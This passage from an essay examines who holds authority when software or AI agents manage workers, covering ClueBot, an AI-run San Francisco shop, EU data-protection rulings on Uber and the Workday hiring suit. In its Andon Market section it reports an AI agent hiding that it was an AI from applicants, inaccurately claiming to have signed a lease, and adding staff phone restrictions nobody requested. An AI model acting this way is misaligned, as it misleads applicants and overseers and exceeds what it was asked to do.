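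Arendt didn't think that rule by nobody excused everyone involved. Autonomies' *Hannah Arendt* recounts that, in an essay on personal responsibility under dictatorship, she asked what distinguished the few who refused to take part from the rest. An office security guard is very different from a functionary of a dictatorship, but a guard could have telephoned the director before going upstairs, and a payroll clerk could have asked why a man with a desk and a manager had stopped being paid.

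### The editors who got a bot changed

Volunteers on Wikipedia once dealt with a program that overruled them, and they fared much better than Diallo. CU Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* reports on a study of ClueBot that Jason Thatcher and colleagues published in January 2026. Wikipedia introduced the bot in 2010 to remove vandalism such as spam, profanity and deliberate falsehoods, and it removed edits without waiting for a person to agree. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process.

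ClueBot caught about 70 per cent of the edits identified as vandalism. The number of good edits it removed by mistake matters more to an honest editor. If 100 of 1,000 edits were vandalism, and a bot removed 70 of those along with 1 per cent of the 900 good ones, nine of its 79 removals, or about one in nine, would be wrong. The encyclopedia may still benefit overall, but the bot may also infuriate nine people who were trying to help.

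The editors objected, and the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements. Contributors couldn't alter the program themselves, but they could go to a committee that decided what the bot was allowed to do, and the committee went back to the developers. The error rate fell over time. Thatcher calls the process a "bot-human-bot negotiation", but the negotiation seems to have been between people, since the developers made the changes to the bot.

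To say no effectively, a person needs the standing to make others listen, enough knowledge to say what is wrong, and some means of changing the result. The three cases differ on each point:

| | Standing | Knowledge | Means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diallo's company | His director objected, but guards and support staff followed the system's orders | Nobody found the cause for three weeks | Nobody could stop the process, though the firm could rehire him afterwards |
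| Blunt's automata | Nobody has any | People may know the laws perfectly well | None |
| ClueBot | Editors could take objections to a committee | Editors could discuss particular mistakes in public | The committee could have the developers change the bot |

Knowledge alone does not help people under Blunt's automata. At Diallo's company, a little more knowledge might have been enough, since a director who knew about the missing renewal on the first day could have asked for the right correction. Instead, she asked support to restore his access, which apparently did not fix the cause. These abilities overlap with effective control, but a firm can have that control while its workers have no way to object. On Wikipedia, the people whose work the bot judged could start the process of changing the bot.

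ClueBot was also an easier case. A volunteer whose edit is removed loses some time and pride, and someone can restore the edit in seconds, whereas Diallo lost three weeks' pay. The editors also argued about the bot during the approval process, when its developers still needed people's agreement. LogisticsCorp's works councils had the same advantage when they bargained over the sensors. The people who join weeks of public debate are probably committed editors, and a newcomer whose first contribution disappears may never learn that there is a committee.

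*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that algorithmic governance becomes "governance by no one" if it lacks justifications, identifiable authors and meaningful reconsideration. It proposes, among other things, an impartial second look, with published timelines and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule. Diallo's company corrected the outcome, late and without back pay, and we don't know whether it changed the rule. Wikipedia's developers did change the rules. A legal right to human review would have helped Diallo only if the reviewer could do more than his director.

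People also have to maintain such arrangements. If Wikipedia's committee dissolved and the developers left while the bot kept running, an editor with a good complaint would soon be writing to people who could only forward it. Diallo's contract lapsed similarly, after the company laid off the person who was supposed to renew it and gave nobody else the task.

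## Who was in charge at the shop run by an AI agent?

In April 2026 a boutique called Andon Market opened in San Francisco, managed by an AI agent named Luna. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as email as well as answer questions. In August the shop's owner announced that a worker had lost their job on Luna's recommendation. Unlike the system that shut Diallo out, Luna could consider a case and give reasons, and the people who had installed it were monitoring it.

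*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) treated the dismissal as the act of Claude, the Anthropic language model that Luna runs on. So did the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor. But The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* stressed that Luna had not decided alone, and the order of events supports that account.

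### What the lab set up and what Luna chose

The owner is Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents handle real businesses. According to The Next Web, it signed a three-year lease and gave Luna internet access, a company card and a budget of $100,000. The lab told Luna to open a shop and run it profitably, though profit wasn't the lab's own main aim. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC that the lab wanted "to collect learnings" for building more ethical systems, according to Moneywise.

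Luna chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours. It worked through email, a phone line, the card and images from a security camera. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described it as effectively the shop's chief executive. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, mentions dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. That week they included ordering tinned seafood and changing the staff schedule. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported it to "the Board".

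The same post says that if the store fails, "it's my failure", but the money was the lab's. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports rent of $7,500 a month and a loss of $62,000 after four months. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) reports that $61,186 was left, implying a loss of about $39,000. One of them may have mistaken the balance for the loss, but the shop hadn't made a profit on either figure. Luna's descriptions of its own role also need checking. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, it once claimed to have signed the lease, which legally required a human notary.

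Luna hired the staff too. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed people by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that mentioning this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises the lab's own launch post, lists this among the behaviour problems the experiment revealed.

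Andon Labs legally employs the people Luna hired, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the lab wrote, as quoted by Claw Times. Luna still made many decisions, including about pay. According to SUCCESS, it paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man, or $60 over a 30-hour week. LobsterBlog reports that Luna raised its offers when people asked. This could explain the gap if the man asked and the women didn't, but that is a guess.

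After a camera image showed a worker using a phone during a slow hour, Luna also added stricter limits on phone use to the staff handbook. Petersson said this felt "dystopian". The lab had supplied the camera and told Luna to make a profit, but it hadn't asked for the new limits.

### Seventeen late shifts

The fullest account of the dismissal is a report by the technology site The Decoder, which the Japanese site TechFeed summarises. Luna had written the handbook six days before it hired the worker. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory, in the lab's word. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) attributes this to the agent's limited working memory.

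The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of them, when nobody else was working, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The worker also asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). When the worker announced another trip to the store, Luna wrote "STOP", because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

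Luna didn't recommend dismissal until the lab stepped in, though accounts differ on whether it had already warned the worker. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and recommended a warning. TechFeed describes this as a spoken caution and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* as a formal warning, but in both accounts it stopped short of dismissal.

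The lab then told Luna that the worker had already had several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole record, listed the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and this time recommended dismissal. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

People at the lab reviewed the recommendation to dismiss the worker and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised that the news was best given in a conversation, which meant by a person. Barmann reports that Luna itself told the worker, but The Next Web and TechFeed agree with Pirate Wires that humans carried out the dismissal.

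### Which model, and how many warnings?

The Next Web says Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed say Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is probably right for the dismissal, because those two accounts follow what the lab published about it in August. PYMNTS also names Sonnet 4.6, but it took that from NBC's coverage of the shop and doesn't connect it with the dismissal. Most likely, the lab changed the model after the opening and The Next Web repeated the old name.

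It is less clear how much Luna had warned the worker. The Next Web says that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, and *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) also mentions repeated warnings. But TechFeed and LobsterBlog report that the lab's own research on its AI managers counted 27 unexcused late arrivals and no warnings. That count covers two businesses and may end before the written warning that the lab later mentioned.

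Luna clearly didn't apply its own policy. Someone who is late for 17 of 23 shifts will, on average, reach three late arrivals after about four shifts. A manager following the handbook would have given a formal warning early on and wouldn't have left 11 late arrivals off the record. The most likely explanation is that Luna excused most of the lateness, that some formal talks and a written warning came later, and that Luna had lost track of those too when it made its first recommendation.

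It would help to know who gave the written warning. If Luna did, the agent had at least begun to discipline the worker before the lab's first prompt, but if someone at the lab did, people were already doing part of Luna's job.

### Did the lab's questions decide the outcome?

Andon Labs admits that Luna "needed a nudge". LobsterBlog goes further and says the lab made clear that it wanted a dismissal. The lab's wording gives this some support, since people seldom ask whether an employee is "really the right fit" when they hope to hear yes. The lab also followed up after Luna's first answer, which was a warning.

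On the other hand, the lab's second prompt supplied a relevant fact. If a store manager recommended a first warning for someone who had already had one, a regional director would point this out, and we wouldn't say the director had made the decision. Whether the lab was correcting Luna or steering it depends on what the lab would have done if Luna had then chosen the two-week improvement plan.

The lab later replayed the case three times with each of seven models. Four of the models recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The other two must have recommended it at most twice each, so between 12 and 16 of the 21 runs ended in a recommendation to dismiss. The replays probably included the lab's prompts. If so, the prompts didn't dictate the answer, because Terra never recommended dismissal.

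Three runs are too few to say much about any one model. A model with an 80 per cent chance of recommending dismissal in each run would do so in all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), so some of the four may be less consistent than they look. A user of the social network X predicted that the older GPT-4o, which had a reputation for agreeing too readily with its users, wouldn't fire anyone. The lab then tested that model as well, and it chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

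Andon Labs concluded that the most advanced models would have reached Luna's verdict and that weaker ones would have hesitated. This could mean that stronger models are better at judging the worker's record, or that they are better at detecting what the questioner wants. The lab could test this by replaying the case with a neutral question, and again with one that hinted at keeping the worker. If the strong models recommended dismissal in both replays as well as the original, that would be much stronger evidence that they based their answer on the record.

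The search for a replacement offers evidence of both machine and human authority. One applicant had changed jobs often and had missed the first interview. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person and treated the job changes as evidence of broad experience. When the lab reminded them of how the dismissed worker had behaved, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs, so the reminder seems to have swayed them. But Luna then failed to reach any of the referees, gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and recommended hiring again, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. The lab's concern evidently hadn't decided the matter for them. In the end Andon Labs required at least one reference, nobody could obtain one, and the applicant didn't get the job.

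### Who made each decision

Some of what happened at the shop came from the lab and some from Luna. Anthropic is a third possible source, because a model picks up habits from the examples and feedback its developer uses to train it, and it carries those habits into any job a customer gives it.

| Decision | Where it came from | Who could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open a shop and make a profit | The lab | The lab |
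| Leave the AI manager out of the job advertisement | Luna | The lab, by requiring disclosure |
| Restrict phones | Luna, using the lab's camera | Luna or the lab |
| Warn staff after three late arrivals | Luna | Luna or the lab |
| Excuse late arrivals and approve all leave | Luna, probably because of its training | The lab in this shop, Anthropic wherever the model runs |
| Review the late worker's record | The lab | The lab |
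| Recommend dismissal | Luna, after two prompts | Luna, if it had new information |
| Dismiss the worker | The lab | The lab |
| Turn down the replacement | The lab, against Luna's advice | The lab |

Luna made most of the decisions about running the shop. The lab made the final decision whenever someone's job was at stake, except when Luna rejected applicants.

Machine and human authority could both be involved in the same decision. The phone rule was Luna's idea, but Luna couldn't have come up with it without a camera. The lab's choice of model mattered too. If the lab had installed GPT-5.6 Terra, the worker might well have kept the job with the same record, handbook and two prompts. The person who picked the model may have been thinking about how well it handled stock orders.

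### Whose leniency was it?

Luna wasn't the only lenient agent. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, and the two agents approved all 26 requests for time off they received, including seven that came at less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed. Both agents paid above the market rate. When one worker at Andon Market wanted to save for a car, Luna let them work every day in May, which may have broken California labour law.

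Forgetting the handbook could explain why Luna excused so many late arrivals, but it can't explain all of this, because a manager doesn't need a handbook to know that a shop can't sell anything while it's closed. Luna wasn't following orders either, since its only general instruction was to make a profit.

LobsterBlog attributes the kindness to training. The café is only modest evidence for this, because the same lab set up both agents and may have made the same mistakes twice. A more useful comparison comes from Andon Labs, which gave various models scenarios in which a worker's interests conflicted with the business's. GLM 5.2 took the employee's side 63 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol took the business's side 74 per cent of the time. If both models were given the same scenarios, the difference came from the models, and so from their developers' choices.

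Those developers probably had no view about a boutique's opening hours. A hotel school might teach its students never to refuse a guest, and a graduate who later manages a warehouse might be unable to bring herself to refuse anyone a day off. The school has shaped how she treats the packers, but it never intended to leave the warehouse unstaffed. It has no say over the rota either, so a packer who wanted Friday off would ask her rather than the school.

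Anthropic has more influence over Luna than the school has over its graduate, because it can retrain the model. But whoever runs a shop can also push against a model's accommodating habits without retraining it. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff, who talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. According to Anthropic, a second agent, named Seymour Cash, then became Claudius's "CEO" to put it under more pressure to perform. Cash could set sales targets, and one of its messages ruled out prices with a margin under 50 per cent. Andon Labs could have done something similar with Luna when the late arrivals began to add up.

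The evidence that the leniency was Luna's own will is weak. Luna later explained the seven-day weeks by saying, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one," but a model's account of its own motives may be a plausible story produced after the event. Dennett's test is whether treating something as an agent helps us predict it, and here it wasn't needed. Anyone who had seen 25 approvals could have predicted the 26th by assuming that Luna approved everything, as a rubber stamp would. The phone rule is better evidence of agency, because to predict it we would have to suppose that Luna wanted staff to pay attention to the shop and took the camera image as a sign that they weren't.

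Luna's leniency does not seem to have expressed anyone's will the way an order does. Training probably inclined Luna to say yes, its poor memory made it lose a rule that might have held it back, and Andon Labs let it carry on. The lab bears the most responsibility because it could have stopped the pattern in an afternoon.

Habits that come from training can change without anyone at the shop deciding that they should. "The models are increasingly being trained to be more ruthless," Petersson said. If Luna did move from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the staff got a somewhat different manager while the handbook and the employer stayed the same. That may have made no difference at Andon Market, but if several thousand shops used one developer's model, a new version could make all their managers stricter in the same week.

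### Did Luna have power of its own?

By Lazar's conditions, Luna would very likely have power over the staff if it could substantially affect them, it could have acted differently, and nobody else had effective control of it.

It partly met the first condition. Luna set hours and rates of pay, which matter a great deal to someone in a shop job, but it couldn't stop anyone's guaranteed wages or end a contract without the lab. Applicants had less protection, because Andon Labs' promise about livelihoods covers the people it employs, and the computer science students were never hired. Each of them may have lost little, since there are other shops. But Luna could turn them away by itself, while it couldn't dismiss a worker who was late 17 times.

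The second condition is easier to meet. Luna gave the lab two courses of action and recommended one, and it had recommended something milder shortly before. That is enough by List's standard, which looks at the options open to a system when we describe it in terms of its goals and information.

The third condition fails because Andon Labs had effective control over Luna. The lab could find out what Luna was doing by reading its conversations. It corrected Luna by sending it back to the handbook, and it overruled Luna on the replacement. It could also have afforded to change the model or close the shop, since it had never expected a profit.

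A defender of the machine-authority view might point out that the lab meant to use this control only rarely. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that human managers step in only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Petersson didn't think the dismissal was illegal or unethical. If the lab checked only whether the dismissal was legal and ethical, Luna chose between dismissal and the improvement plan, and the lab merely confirmed that the choice was allowed.

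This is a fair point about the review, but it doesn't fit the lab's earlier interventions. Excusing a late worker wasn't obviously illegal or unethical, yet the lab intervened. Hiring an applicant without references isn't illegal either, and the lab prevented it. Andon Labs stepped in when it thought that Luna was managing badly, as a head office would. At least one human was making decisions at Andon Market in August, although Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes the lab's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers".

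Luna probably had a little power of its own over decisions that nobody checked, such as the weekly schedule and the first choice among applicants. The lab left those decisions to Luna to see what would happen. The lab could have taken them back at any time but chose not to intervene.

The workers' remarks suggest that Luna didn't have much authority either. One of them told Pirate Wires, "It's the easiest job I've ever had," and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". He wasn't upset about the dismissal of his former colleague, whom he thought unreliable, and was more worried that Luna wasn't making the shop any money. Ynet, relaying TIME's report, says workers found the experience of an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Someone can find a manager disgusting and still obey it, but the worker who bought the snacks did neither what Luna asked nor what the handbook required.

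The café's staff laughed at their manager, Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the staff displayed such purchases to customers. The shelf suggests that the baristas weren't much afraid of Mona's authority, but it doesn't prove that Mona had none, since plenty of people mock a boss whose orders they follow.

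One incident suggests the opposite. In June two visitors from a psychiatry department in Boston tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The worker on duty couldn't accept cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, and the mugs arrived broken. In refusing payment, the worker was plainly treating some rule as binding. The rule may have been the lab's or Luna's, but nobody in the shop could change it while Luna was offline.

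Andon Labs kept control of Luna largely because studying AI agents is its business and it had only one shop to watch, in San Francisco. A chain that installed 300 such agents to save on managers' salaries would have less reason to read their conversations. The chain also couldn't count on the agents to report trouble, since Luna checked the late worker's record against the handbook only when somebody asked.

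## Whom does the law treat as the boss?

If a chain put 300 AI agents in charge of its shops and stopped reading their conversations, a court would still have little trouble identifying the chain as the staff's employer, just as Andon Labs, not Luna, employed the people at Andon Market. Software can't make an employment contract in its own right, own assets or be sued. If a judge found it illegal that the women at Andon Market earned $2 an hour less than the man, an order against Luna would be useless, because the money on Luna's card belonged to Andon Labs.

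The law therefore assigns responsibility to a person or company that can pay compensation, carry out an order and be penalized for ignoring it. Diez, in *From Hire to Fire*, gives an American example. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, alleged that a tutoring company's software automatically rejected older applicants. The company settled for $365,000 and agreed to restrict its use of such tools. Diez notes that many proposed rules on AI at work add no new duties and only clarify that existing employment law applies when an employer delegates a decision to software.

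Courts look past the program to the firm, which seems to favour the by-proxy view. But a court may treat the firm as the boss because it has authority over the workers, or only because somebody has to pay. Legal disputes over whether the firm really made the decision are more informative.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing" that change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. A company can still make such decisions in a few cases, for instance if the decision is necessary for a contract, but it must then let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

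On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 in three linked judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Drivers, mostly from the UK, had asked the companies to explain how their software worked. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the court classed several processes as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring how likely drivers were to commit fraud, and deactivating accounts.

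The judgment on deactivation concerned four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and permanently barred from its app. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process that Uber set out in its defence. Software first used dozens of rules to look for possible signs of fraud, such as a driver cancelling several rides within a short time. Two members of Uber's risk team in Kraków, Poland, then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to examine other facts besides the software's output.

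According to Fountain Court (2023), the lower court had accepted that people were involved in the decisions. The Court of Appeal ruled that, in three of the four cases, Uber had failed to show that their involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown that anyone contacted those three drivers before closing their accounts, and the messages they received mentioned no particular conduct. Uber's privacy statement described deactivation for fraud as an automated decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had temporarily blocked a driver's account and talked to the driver before deciding.

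The remaining driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The court thought the interview made real human involvement plausible enough.

An interview is useful evidence of human review, but someone could listen to a driver without having the authority to keep the account open, and a reviewer in Kraków could have studied a driver's trips closely without telephoning. European guidelines on the GDPR require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). The court found that Uber hadn't proved such a review took place, which is weaker than finding that nobody looked. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on Uber, since only Uber knew what its reviewers did.

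The court therefore held Uber answerable for three decisions that, as far as Uber could show, no person had really made. It didn't have to find a manager who wanted these drivers gone, because Uber was the controller. The ruling also isn't evidence that the software had power of its own, because the program seems to have applied rules written in advance, and Uber could presumably have restored any of the accounts.

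Uber and Ola also argued that explaining their software would reveal trade secrets. The court thought a complete refusal was disproportionate and required them to disclose which factors the software considered and roughly how much each one counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

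Metikoš criticizes the judgments for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A driver can lose that right if a person makes the final decision, even when an algorithm handled most of the process. Employers could then have a reason to add a human reviewer even if doing so doesn't improve decisions. Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020, and Metikoš hopes that view will prevail.

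The German credit agency Schufa scores people's creditworthiness, and banks use the scores when they decide on loans. Biber recounts a case about these scores in which Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, argued that the score is itself the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The bank's own step is then a formality. The Court took much the same view in December 2023. On this reasoning, an employer couldn't avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve" under every score.

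### A person must close the account

The EU has since passed a law specifically about platforms, the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831). About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The Directive includes measures to help determine which of them are employees, but its rules on algorithmic management also protect those who are self-employed. The main ones are:

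- **Information.** Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what those systems take into account. They may not process some kinds of data at all, such as data about a worker's emotional state.
- **Oversight.** At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers. The people responsible need the training and authority to override a decision, and platforms may not punish them for using it.
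- **Account closures.** A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.
- **Review.** Workers can demand an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported. They can also ask the platform to review it, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

The words "or supported" preserve the right to an explanation when a person signs the decision. Metikoš found that the Amsterdam judgments left a gap in such cases.

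The invented courier scored 0.726 when the cut-off was 0.75. Under the Directive, the program could recommend closing her account, but a manager would have to decide. If he thinks nobody below 0.75 should stay, he may need only a few seconds. The program could also leave her account open and offer her so few jobs that she gives up. A court would have to settle whether that counts as equivalent harm.

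The Directive covers only digital labour platforms. It wouldn't help a picker in an ordinary warehouse or an assistant in a shop like Andon Market, even if the same program managed them.

Nor does it help most couriers yet, because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has written it into national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for doing so (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Simet and Bacciarelli named three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*).

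About half of the other countries were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its law. A month before the deadline, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the states, had recently had to ask the government for a draft bill. The late countries risk fines. Stawiska also reports that unions have warned that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. For now, if a program closes a Berlin courier's account, she has to rely mainly on the GDPR and ordinary German law.

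### Can a software supplier be the employer's agent?

The Amsterdam rulings concerned companies that ran their own systems. Many employers rent systems from a supplier, and a lawsuit in California is testing whether the supplier can be liable too.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He says every company rejected him, often within minutes and often before anyone there had opened his file. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that in February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

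Mobley had to explain why laws about employers should apply to a company that was never going to employ him. He argued that Workday was an employment agency, but the court disagreed because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). He had more success arguing that Workday was an agent of its customers. The main US laws against discrimination at work count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it the traditional hiring task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

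Lin wrote that the software, as the complaint described it, was "not simply implementing in a rote way" the employers' criteria but participating in the decision. She also found nothing in federal discrimination law that distinguishes delegating a task to an automated agent from delegating it to a human one. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that the ruling was partly meant to avoid loopholes. Without it, an employer might say that it did not know how the software chose, and the supplier might say that it was not the employer.

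Lazar similarly distinguishes mere tools from systems that might hold power of their own, but Lin asked whether the software's maker was the employer's agent. Although she wrote of automated agents, the defendant is Workday, a company that can pay damages.

In law, an agent acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. An employer can't inspect Workday's secret decision rules or supervise them as they run, so it is unclear whether the employer has that control. Chang argues that the law requires only a right of control, which a principal keeps even if it rarely uses it. An employer can cancel the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual rejections, and Chang thinks this is enough to make Workday its agent.

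The ruling let Mobley pursue claims of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. His claims of intentional discrimination failed. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 or older. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could become the largest of its kind.

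Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal law on age discrimination doesn't protect job applicants against disparate impact. HR Dive reports that appeal courts in two other regions have held the same. Lin rejected the argument, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. A request to certify a wider class was still pending in the spring, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. All these rulings concern which claims may proceed and for whom, not whether Workday's software discriminated against anybody.

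The EEOC had supported the agent theory, but in January 2025 it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and that April the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the theory survives because it rests on the word "agent" in the statutes, not on the EEOC's opinion. California has widened its own definition of an agent, according to Diez.

### From liability to control

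The law often holds people responsible for things they couldn't have controlled. If a careless bus driver crashes, the bus company usually has to compensate the passengers, even though nobody at head office could have controlled the bus. There are good reasons for this, since the company chose the driver, earns money from the route and can buy insurance. But we can't infer from a company's liability that it was in control.

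The same goes for management software. Chang's argument about Workday concerns a right to control rather than effective control, which is the practical ability to do so. If an employer has a contractual right to override every rejection but no staff to read them, it controls the screening in law and has almost no control in fact. A defender of the by-proxy view therefore can't show that the employer exercises authority just by citing its liability.

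A company may also control workers without the law treating it as their employer. Bronowicka and Kocher describe food delivery in Germany, where subcontracting separates the riders' formal employer from the platform. The Bundesrat has suggested making platforms employ riders directly, which would align the law more closely with who controls the work in practice.

Dutch courts have disagreed about whether Uber employs its drivers. A district court found that it did, partly because of algorithmic management and the disciplining effect of ratings, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status Uber*. Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal refused in January 2026 to grant that status to the drivers as a whole. The same court had already held Uber responsible for closing drivers' accounts.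 A court can therefore hold a company responsible for a dismissal without deciding that it was the worker's boss.

### Does a signature restore control?

A rule that a person must approve each dismissal would have helped Ibrahim Diallo, the developer whose contract lapsed because nobody renewed it. The Directive wouldn't have covered him, but under a similar rule his company's system would have needed a person's approval before disabling his key card. His managers wanted him to stay, so the dismissal would probably have stopped there. Requiring approval works well when nobody is making the decision, because inaction no longer leads to dismissal.

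Human review is less effective when a reviewer has hundreds of cases and good reason to agree with the software. DLA Piper warns that if reviewers have little time, information or practical authority, human review can become "an evidentiary label" instead of a safeguard. The reviewer may also take the blame for a decision she had no real chance to change. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

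EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions. That standard is demanding, but a platform could test its own reviewers against it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects the methods to range from checklists to experiments. A checklist would establish that Uber had a risk team and a protocol. For an experiment, a platform could mix 20 closures it knows are mistaken into a month's 400 real cases. If the reviewers stop 17 of the 20, they are exercising some control, but if they stop only two, their signatures add very little. Counting how often reviewers overrule the software in ordinary use would be less informative, since a low count might only mean that the software is rarely wrong.

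Signatures are also impractical for most of what management software does. Nobody could approve every ride Uber offers when a driver may have 15 seconds to accept. These small decisions can add up to a large part of someone's income. In a Dutch collective action, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also break Article 22. The foundation's economists estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in their Dutch data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are a claimant's preliminary figures, and no court has ruled on them. But if they are roughly right, much of the harm would remain even if people approved every account closure. People would have to control pay and ride offers by changing the rules rather than approving each result.

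Liability can give a firm a reason to gain control over a decision, even where it doesn't prove that the firm already has control. In the earlier example, the supermarket wouldn't spend €40 to review an assistant's lost Saturday shift, because the mistake cost the store only €20 and the assistant €104. If the law made the store compensate her, leaving the decision alone would cost it €124, so the review would be worth paying for. But this depends on workers making claims. If only one in ten did, the store's expected cost would be about €30, and it would skip the review again.

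Holding a firm liable doesn't enable it to overrule a system if it has lost that ability and can't afford to regain it. If a packer sued the hypothetical company that can't overrule the system running its 300 warehouses, she might win a court order to restore her hours. But the company could only pay her damages, and the system would still set her shifts.

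## Is being under a machine different from being under a person?

A packer whose hours depend on a system that nobody can overrule may be no worse off, in hours or pay, than a packer with an unreasonable human manager, but she might still mind more, or less. Psychologists have tested this by comparing people who believe a program is managing them with people who believe a person is. But people can be calm about a bad arrangement or upset by a good one, so their reactions can't settle whether a machine boss wrongs them differently from a human one. Philosophers disagree about that, partly because they disagree about what is wrong with having a boss at all.

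### Fifteen minutes under a fixed script

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, surveyed 488 people in the UK and found that 66 per cent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice the share who disapproved of AI assistants or AI co-workers. People were less accepting of AI managers if they expected to lose their autonomy (a correlation of −0.46), to have no way to appeal (−0.43) or to get less respect (−0.40). Acceptance was much more weakly correlated with whether they thought an AI manager would be good at the job (0.15).

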